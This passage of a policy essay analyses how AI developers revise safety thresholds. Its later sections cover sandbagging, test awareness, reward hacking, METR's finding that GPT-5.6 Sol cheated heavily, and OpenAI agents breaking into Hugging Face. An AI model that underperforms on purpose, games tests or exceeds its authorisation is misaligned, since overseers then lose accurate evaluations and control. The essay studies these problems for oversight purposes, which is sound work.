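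This had a limited effect. Crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to examine the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own, and to explain how it had reduced that risk. Anthropic had already promised similar reports for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 of its policy requires it to report regularly on the risks of its public models. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to decide whether a model can do a junior researcher's job.

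The remaining threshold also became more precise. Since July 2026, Anthropic has considered it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, the effective scale of training grows ninefold in a normal year, so twice the pace would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to ninefold, AI would also have doubled the pace, because two threefold years make a ninefold increase. But Anthropic confirmed in July that such a case would not meet the threshold, because a steady overall pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration.

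That is a fair reading of the danger Anthropic had in mind, but it would leave the company below its threshold when half of all progress already came from AI. Changing this definition also affects both of the company's remaining promises to delay and the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the changes to both thresholds.

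A company can also leave a risk out of its thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the main developers' cyber thresholds. Its entry for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy describes a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but lists no risk level. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 have no separate cyber threshold.

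### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It now sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its harm may build up slowly and is hard to measure. OpenAI did not say how close its models were to the old persuasion limits, so readers of the announcement couldn't tell whether the change had removed an obstacle to releasing them.

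Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies were considering similar technology and much the same research, so neither can have based its decision on the evidence alone.

Google's cyber threshold in that version has a different weakness, which is its vague wording. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, a model crosses the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google could become more tolerant about what counts as "sufficient", and the change wouldn't appear in a history of revisions. The developer Magic instead uses a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs as one of its criteria, so everyone could see if it changed ten to twenty.

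G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises to define a higher threshold once a model reaches the existing one. Adding a higher threshold loosens the rules only if G42 drops or delays the duties at the existing one. For example, if a model at level 50 needs a filter, and G42 adds a requirement for stronger security at level 70, the model at 50 still needs its filter.

The rewrite that OpenAI began in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, needs the same check. If the new text keeps the definition of Critical but requires safeguards only at release, and no longer during development, OpenAI will have loosened the rule without changing the threshold.

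### When a competitor releases first

Some companies' frameworks state when they may loosen their own requirements. OpenAI's allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

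Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of attacks and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91%, provided it met the other conditions. If the competitor had a clause like OpenAI's, it couldn't then drop to 89%, because it too would have to stay above its rival. Two companies with this clause therefore can't take turns undercutting each other, but a third company without it can lower the limit for both. If that company releases a model at 70%, both can drop to 71%.

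Anthropic's policy also has a clause that could tighten its protections. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not to delay a model while it does so.

### How small additions accumulate

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, another GovAI analysis, describes marginal risk as a generally sensible measure. Possible baselines it lists include human performance, the company's own previous model and the world as it was in 2023. Some companies have begun to use competitors' current models as the baseline.

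Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use to measure a new model's added risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen warn that with a post-AI baseline, each new model can seem to add little risk even as the total risk grows.

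Suppose the chance of a certain disaster would be 1% a year without AI, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk with existing models. If each release adds the maximum, the first raises the risk to 1.1%, the second to 1.2% and the tenth to 2%. Every company has obeyed the rule, but the risk has doubled. If the rule had measured the increase from the world without AI, the second release would have failed. If the limit were instead a tenth of the current risk, the permitted increase would grow with each release, and ten releases would bring the total to about 2.6%.

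This can happen without any company rewriting its policy, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across companies, and recommend that companies state the maximum risk they will accept. Under a stated maximum of 1.5%, the sixth release in the example would fail however little risk it added.

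There is a good argument for the post-AI baseline when attackers can easily switch between models. If a criminal can already get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model, a second company's filter won't stop him, and it may refuse legitimate questions from scientists. But the competitor might later repair its filter or withdraw its model, and then the second company's weak filter would be the problem. Two careless companies could also cite each other's weak safeguards indefinitely, and each would be right that improving only its own would change little.

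The argument is much weaker for accidents. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. The chance of a pandemic within a year is about 11% with one laboratory and about 21% with two, so the second adds almost as much danger as the first. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is more like the laboratory than the filter, since one company's failure does not make another's harmless.

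Marginal risk can also determine which dangers a framework covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". OpenAI's "net new" criterion is similar. If existing tools include last year's AI models, a framework could stop covering a danger because the models that created it are already on sale.

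Anthropic's policy partly limits this. If the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its models and protections with those of competitors, and it promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model's absolute risk is significant. These rules make the argument visible, but they don't cap the total risk.

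### When the tests run out

A threshold is hard to enforce when a company's tests can't show which side of it a model is on. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish.

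The same thing happened with AI research. In its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model's scores on most of the automated tests were too close to the top to be informative. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that three months of work on the tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

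These employees were probably among the best-informed people to ask, since they could try the model on their own work. But there were only 16 of them. If one in ten eligible staff thought the model was good enough, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. The respondents also worked for the company that would take on extra duties if they answered yes. This could have influenced even honest answers, because "entry-level researcher" and "replacement" leave plenty of room for interpretation.

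The survey also measured employees' opinions, although the threshold concerned what the model could do. A stronger version would ask employees to name tasks that the model would still fail in three months, and then test the model on those tasks. If the model succeeded at most of them, Anthropic would know to give the next survey less weight. Anthropic described its assessments as "more subjective than we would like".

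### Findings against the company's interest

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that a model crossed one of their thresholds, so companies do not always move thresholds to keep models from crossing them. Anthropic's cautious decision on Claude Opus 4.7 concerned its threshold for known weapons, which it calls CB-1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution in February 2026, seven months before it put Astra at Critical.

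OpenAI's description of Astra closely matches the definition of Critical from 17 months earlier, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues. The company therefore seems to have kept that definition until a model met it, which is strong evidence that companies don't always redefine a threshold before a model reaches it. But calling Astra Critical was less damaging to the company than it might have been, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. After that, it would have been awkward for OpenAI to deny that its best model was exceptionally good at hacking.

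Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision doesn't show that a threshold worked, because a company can cancel a release for safety reasons without any rule that requires it to.

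Anthropic made a similar choice in November 2026. It raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and moved the start of that training from November to January. According to Mathur, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. On either account, Anthropic tightened its practice nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. In April, it had said it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

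Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article from the same month, states that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market launch. This evidence is weaker because the article is AI-written and relies on the headline and opening of a Financial Times report. If the claim is true, the revised policy can still impose duties when they are commercially inconvenient.

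Readers can also check Anthropic's softer goals against their original wording, which the company archives in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One goal was to build an internal method for defeating its own weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal met on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but because the original wording was archived, it could not have made the goal easier without readers being able to tell.

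### Learning, competition or self-interest?

All three explanations fit some of the record. If companies are learning, they should tighten some rules and loosen others, and they should be able to name what they learned. The longer testing interval of October 2024 fits this fairly well, because Anthropic had found that the shorter one led to rushed work. The new weapons threshold partly fits, since it became stricter about harm and looser about help. The May 2025 security change fits poorly, because Anthropic cited no new fact.

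Competitive pressure best explains why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and it is the reason the company emphasises. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the idea predated the results on Claude Opus 4.6. That doesn't rule out self-interest, since a company may foresee a year ahead that a rule will become burdensome. But if competition was the real reason, Anthropic should accept a strict rule once it applies to all developers.

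The evidence is mixed. The law Amodei wants would bind every leading developer. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress. Calvin says it would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. He also objects that Anthropic keeps a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, which he says has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic can revise its more demanding promises without much legal risk.

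In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, and pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Likewise, almost any single revision could be sincere, forced or convenient, and outsiders can't tell which from the company's own explanation.

If companies were acting from self-interest, they would loosen mainly the rules that were about to stop them, and leave alone or even tighten those that barely constrained them. Anthropic's record partly matches this. Since 2024 it has added duties to publish risk reports, disclose redactions and consult its oversight trust, but it has narrowed its promises to stop. However, a company would also reasonably offer disclosure if it believed that stopping while its competitors continued would achieve nothing, so the pattern fits competitive pressure as well.

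Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. A security audit from before 14 May 2025 would show whether Anthropic needed the narrower ASL-3 standard to avoid a delay. Comparing dated drafts of a revision with dated test results would show which came first. A company could also judge its new models under both the old and the new wording for a year after each change, so that everyone could see which releases the revision had made possible.

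## What if the AI system under test gains from a lower score?

An honest developer can still get a misleading score, because the score also depends on what the model does during the test. If a high score on a test of dangerous capability leads to restrictions, such as less access to tools or a cancelled release, a model that acts to preserve its own access has an incentive to score low.

An AI system that gains from a lower score may sandbag, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines as strategic underperformance during evaluation. This excludes ordinary failure and refusals on safety grounds. Researchers sometimes induce sandbagging to study it, but the worry for whoever sets the threshold is a model that sandbags because of something it learned in training.

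### Does the system have to want anything?

Economic models of sandbagging assume that the AI system has preferences, which many people will find hard to accept. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers two ways to understand this. Taken literally, a system's preferences are the rewards it pursues, though training makes these complex and hard to read. "Preferences" can also be shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent, an economist can predict them by treating the system as if it were maximising something, whatever happens inside it. This second reading requires fewer assumptions, but it is little use for a system whose choices change with every rewording of the prompt.

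A model might score lower on purpose because it recognises a test and works out how its score will affect its later treatment, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection can produce the same behaviour without any such understanding. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, all of which can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks. By accident, ten of them solve only 45 when a prompt looks like a test. Extra duties begin at 50, so the developer releases only versions that score below that. Every version it releases will have the quirk, although none of them planned anything and the developer may not know the quirk exists.

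According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra and other reports by developers and evaluators, recent models can underperform on tests without being detected and often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from adversarial tests. The findings are therefore evidence that Astra is capable of evasion, but much weaker evidence that it would attempt it unprompted.

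People disagree about how reassuring it is when nobody finds sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a model to check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for underperformance or refusals. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He expects this to stop being true just when the danger becomes serious.

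A model's awareness that it is being tested creates a similar difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what Astra's alignment tests can show, and the news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reached much the same conclusion about its own tests. Test awareness is also hard to measure. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two of Anthropic's measures of it for Claude Opus 4.8 pointed in opposite directions.

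### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Bergemann and colleagues base their model on the premise that a system can imitate a weaker one by leaving tasks unsolved, but can't imitate a stronger one because it can't solve the extra tasks.

Suppose a setter thinks a model is equally likely to be strong, meaning it can solve 61 of the hacking tasks, or weak, meaning it can solve only 38. Suppose also that strong models hold back 40% of the time and score 38 when they do. If the model scores 61, the setter knows it is strong. Out of 100 such models, 50 weak ones and 20 strong ones would score 38, so a score of 38 lowers the chance that the model is strong only from 50% to about 29%. If strong models always held back, every model would score 38 and the chance would stay at 50%.

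An extremely low score can reveal that a system is failing on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how psychologists detect people who fake an impairment on multiple-choice tests. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score near chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tries. But this method can't detect a system that knows the answers and scores 25.

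### Permissions that leave no reason to hide

If a system can choose its score in this way, the setter must be careful about which permissions it attaches to each score. Bergemann and colleagues show that the limit on what a system may do must never become tighter as the system demonstrates more capability. If a score of 60 brought fewer permissions than a score of 40, a system able to score 60 could score 40 and keep the wider permissions. A capability threshold that triggers restrictions creates this incentive.

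The setter's loss from following the rule depends on whether stronger systems are better or worse aligned with the setter's aims. Suppose a company uses an AI system to make purchases. The right amount for each purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The system knows the right amount but prefers to spend more, and the company can impose a spending limit. The company's loss rises with the square of the error.

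A strong system can make purchases of up to 1,000 dollars and prefers to overspend by 400. If the company knew a system was strong, it would set a limit of 600 dollars. That limit affects purchases whose right amount is between 200 and 1,000 dollars, and 600 is the average of those amounts. A weak system can't make purchases above 800 dollars and prefers to overspend by only 100, so the company would let it spend the full 800. But if the company offered these two limits, the strong system would pretend to be weak to get the higher one. If strong and weak systems are equally common, the company can do no better than to ignore the test and set one limit of about 708 dollars for both.

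The problem disappears if the strong system is the better aligned one. Suppose the strong system overspends by 100 and the weak one by 400. The company would then want to set a limit of 900 for the strong system and 600 for the weak one. The strong system has no reason to look weak, and the weak one can't look strong, so the company does as well as if it knew everything about both.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. A single limit for all systems does as well as any limits based on testing if bias rises with capability, and testing works perfectly if bias falls with capability. If systems of middling capability are the most biased, the best policy gives a range of them the same limit and relaxes it only for systems shown to be much more capable.

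This is discouraging for capability thresholds, because the people who want them often worry that stronger systems will be harder to control. But the model is deliberately simple: its setter knows how bias changes with capability and can adjust only a limit on the system's actions. A real threshold can require better security against thieves, which needn't reduce what the system may do. A system that cared only about its own permissions would lose nothing by triggering that requirement, although the developer would still have to pay for it. Better elicitation would also help, because a strong system could no longer pass for every weaker one.

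### The more a score matters, the less it reveals

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, works out how far a system would lower its score. The system takes a test in the first period and may be deployed in the second. It bears a cost for scoring below its ability, equal to half the square of the shortfall. But the higher the score that the setter takes into account, the less likely the setter is to deploy it. Like the Soviet manager in Weitzman's model, the system weighs a loss now against better treatment later. Its best score is

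score = η − δBων,

or zero if that comes out negative. Here η is the system's true capability, B is the value it places on deployment, and δ is how much it discounts the future. The setter uses the result with probability ω. Each extra point on a score that the setter uses lowers the chance of deployment by ν points.

Suppose the system can solve 60% of the tasks (η = 0.6), and let B = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and ν = 0.5. Suppose also that the chance of deployment is 90% if the setter ignores the result. If the setter always uses the result, the shortfall is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the system scores 40%.

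The system stops at 40% because scoring any lower would reduce its payoff. An honest score of 60% gives it a 60% chance of deployment, worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A score of 40% raises the chance to 70%, worth 0.28, and subtracting 0.02 for the shortfall leaves 0.26. A score of 20% raises the chance to 80%, worth 0.32, but subtracting 0.08 for the larger shortfall leaves 0.24, the same as scoring honestly.

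If the setter uses the result only half the time, the system scores 50%. If the setter never uses it, the system scores its true 60%. The test records performance perfectly in all three cases, so a more accurate test wouldn't help. The setter gets the most accurate score when it has promised to ignore the score. It then deploys the system 90% of the time, however dangerous the system is.

In this example, a setter that knew all the numbers could correct the scores by adding 20 points to each. Tian's formula gives every system the same shortfall unless its score reaches zero, and adding a constant wouldn't change the incentive to hide. But the setter would have to know how much the system values deployment, which Tian assumes rather than measures. The correction also fails at the bottom of the scale, because a system able to solve 20% of the tasks and one able to solve 5% would both score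 zero.

Another option is to make the system lose more by underperforming, perhaps by rewarding full effort in training. If it lost twice as much from any given shortfall, it would hide 10 points instead of 20. The formula would also apply to a developer that profits from deployment and suffers some loss from running a weak test.

### When an evaluation covers only part of the work

An AI system can also raise its score on an evaluation without doing what the designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to this problem, treating the different qualities of an AI agent's work as the tasks. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation, which measures only some of these qualities, and partly on the designer's real aims, which the agent has absorbed to some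 extent.

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two qualities, each worth the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluation rewards the first at its true value and ignores the second, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's aims. The designer wants an even split, but the agent puts 80 units into the first quality and 20 into the second. This lowers the total value from about 14.1 to 13.4, or by 5%.

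Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in their model as long as the evaluation influences the agent and leaves out some quality. The agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and the overall result is always worse than the best possible one. They call this an equilibrium because the agent is doing the best it can given its incentives. Adding one missing quality to the evaluation does not solve the problem if others remain.

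They also prove that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools, because evaluators have to check many pairs of tools as well as each tool. The table assumes that every pair matters and that evaluators can run five checks per tool. Its last column uses the assumptions of the two-quality example.

| Tools | Qualities to check | Share measured | Share of value lost |
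|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage shrinks, but their proof doesn't establish this, and the last column is a counterexample. When evaluators measure almost nothing, few qualities attract extra effort, so the agent has less reason to neglect the rest. In this model, an agent that nobody measured would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted.

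An agent can put too little effort into a measured quality even when the evaluation rewards it above its true value, so their claim that the agent will put too much effort into any such quality is also too strong. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, and the evaluation rewards the first at 3 times its value, the second at 1.2 times and the third not at all. Under the same assumptions as before, the agent splits 100 units of effort into about 73, 22 and 5. The second quality gets less than the ideal 33 or so because the first draws effort away from it.

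The model also treats each measured quality separately. A single overall score would cause no distortion if it weighted every quality as the designer does, though building one would be very hard. Wang and Huang object, correctly, that one number loses most of the information about the work, but such a score could still rank results correctly.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that around this point, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off. Both conjectures assume that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, which Wang and Huang call plausible but not undeniable. The argument for the first also needs a condition about the gains from manipulation that they have not verified in general.

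### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR had to decide how to score a model that cheated on its tests. It was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The test uses over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

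| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way a test scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Discarding them also leaves only six results, and METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. If a legal duty began at a time horizon of 40 hours, Sol's estimate would fall below that threshold under METR's standard method and above it under either of the others.

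None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, even if it isn't trying to score low. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. But finding and exploiting faults in software is a dangerous skill, so an evaluator measuring hacking ability wouldn't want to ignore it.

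METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

The case also weakens the assumption that a system can't fake a high score. A model that finds the test's answers can look more capable than it is, so a high score is good evidence of ability only if the evaluator knows how the model got it.

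METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether such models have improved or are hiding their misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

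## Do outside evaluators report more truthfully?

Only the developer can give an outside evaluator deep access to its internal systems. The developer also usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it. The evaluator gains less than the developer does from a flattering result, but it can still lose a lot by reporting an unflattering one.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model exceeds a threshold. Future work for the developer is worth $4 million to the evaluator, and an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points, so reporting truthfully costs it $2 million on average. If exposure of a softened report would cost it $10 million in lost reputation, softening pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. If someone other than the developer hired the evaluator and paid it regardless of its findings, a truthful report would cost it nothing,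 and even a small chance of exposure would deter it from softening the report.

A developer that picks its own evaluator can get a favourable report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the limit on a test is 50, and five evaluators with different methods would score the same model at 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60. A developer that knows their methods hires the first. If someone chose the evaluator at random, the model would exceed the limit three times in five. Bond sellers could shop for ratings similarly before the 2008 financial crisis, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI audits could repeat the mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

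Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. AI evaluators are more exposed to pressure from a client than Arthur Andersen, which had many others, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

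Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR takes no payment from them, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

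### What the evaluator knows and its readers don't

An outside evaluator also has hidden information, including how hard it looked and what it agreed not to publish.

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

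Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A thorough search would find the ability 90% of the time if it existed, and a hurried one 30% of the time. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2%, but if a hurried search finds nothing, it falls only to about 15%. An evaluator could truthfully report finding nothing in either case, so a reader who doesn't know how the evaluator searched can't tell which figure applies.

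The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had similar limits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, began with two days on site at OpenAI and ended up with six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

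Mother Jones concludes that this was not a complete study. That is fair, but readers know about the shortcuts because the investigators admitted them. An evaluator that took the same shortcuts without admitting them would have looked more thorough.

Readers can't judge what a contract has kept out of a report unless the evaluator publishes the contract's terms. AEF-1 includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The answers at least let readers distinguish an evaluator that had no time to run a test from one that had no permission to publish the result, but they are self-reported.

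### The factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different rules make auditors more honest comes from the pollution audits whose readings bunched just under the legal limit. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year test of a different system, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

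The researchers randomly selected 233 of the 473 factories in their sample, all around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, for the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended partly on how well its readings matched the repeats.

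Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one. So they must have known how to measure pollution properly, and the false reports came mainly from their incentives.

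Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those under the old one. On a normal curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. More accurate reports would probably have reduced emissions less if factories hadn't expected the regulator to act on them.

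Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The parts seem to need each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has no reason to please the factory, but it also has no reason to take the measurement unless someone might check it. If the regulator had added only the repeat measurements, honest auditors would still have lost clients. A government that copied only the random assignment shouldn't count on getting the 80% result.

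### From chimneys to models

AI evaluation has the conflict of interest that the experiment addressed, but several of the conditions that made the remedy work are missing.

Repeating a dangerous-capability test is harder than repeating an emissions reading from a chimney, because the score depends on how well the evaluators elicit the model's abilities. If one team gets a score of 38 and a second team with better tools gets 61, the first team may have been dishonest, lazy or less skilled. Penalizing every mismatch would punish the team in all three cases, and it might lead evaluators to copy one another's methods so that their scores agree.

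Random assignment also requires interchangeable evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of them specialise, so it would make little sense to draw lots between, for example, SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities, and METR, which mostly studies autonomous AI agents. There are also too few leading developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on anything like its original scale.

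The Gujarat reform also needed only to get auditors to report what they could already measure. Even with perfect incentives, an AI evaluator who has four days to test a model may not know whether it can help build a weapon.

The central pool would be the easiest part of the reform to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, financed mostly by developers, that would select and pay assessors. If each developer contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company that spent between 19 and 100 billion dollars would pay roughly 10 to 50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period so that they didn't grow dependent on one company. More than one person would review each assessment, but the plan doesn't include routine repeat tests like those in Gujarat.

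A shared fund weakens any single developer's influence over its evaluator. It does less about an interest that all the contributors share, such as a lenient standard for what counts as dangerous, since they could all threaten to stop paying. The best-known evaluators may also be limited less by money than by access, which they can't buy. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

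### Secret questions and paying customers

Researchers can't easily vary the rules for real AI evaluators, but they can vary them in a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four kinds of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. Language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders over 40 simulated months. In another version, every decision followed simple rules.

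They mainly studied what happens when an evaluator keeps its test questions secret, a common defence against developers who train for the test. They compared each published score with how well the model served the customers who cared about the skills it tested. When all the tests were secret, the gap between the two shrank on 10 of 13 tests but widened on the other three.

The gap can widen because a secret test may reward a slightly different mix of skills from the one it is supposed to measure. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge. It would score 60.5 on a medical test that gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%. If the secret questions weight the two skills equally, its score rises to 65, although the model is no better at medicine. If the test was meant to give reasoning 65% of the weight, equal weighting would instead lower the score from 69.5 to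 65.

The pattern was stable across runs, but it disappeared when the researchers kept the questions secret and left the mix of skills unchanged. However, they had chosen the skills, the weights and the customers' needs themselves, and some of those choices determined which tests got worse. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set, the gap never widened on the medical and legal tests in the rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues say the simulation is a source of hypotheses and doesn't predict any real market. Still, it gives evaluators a reason to check that their secret questions measure the same skills as their public ones.

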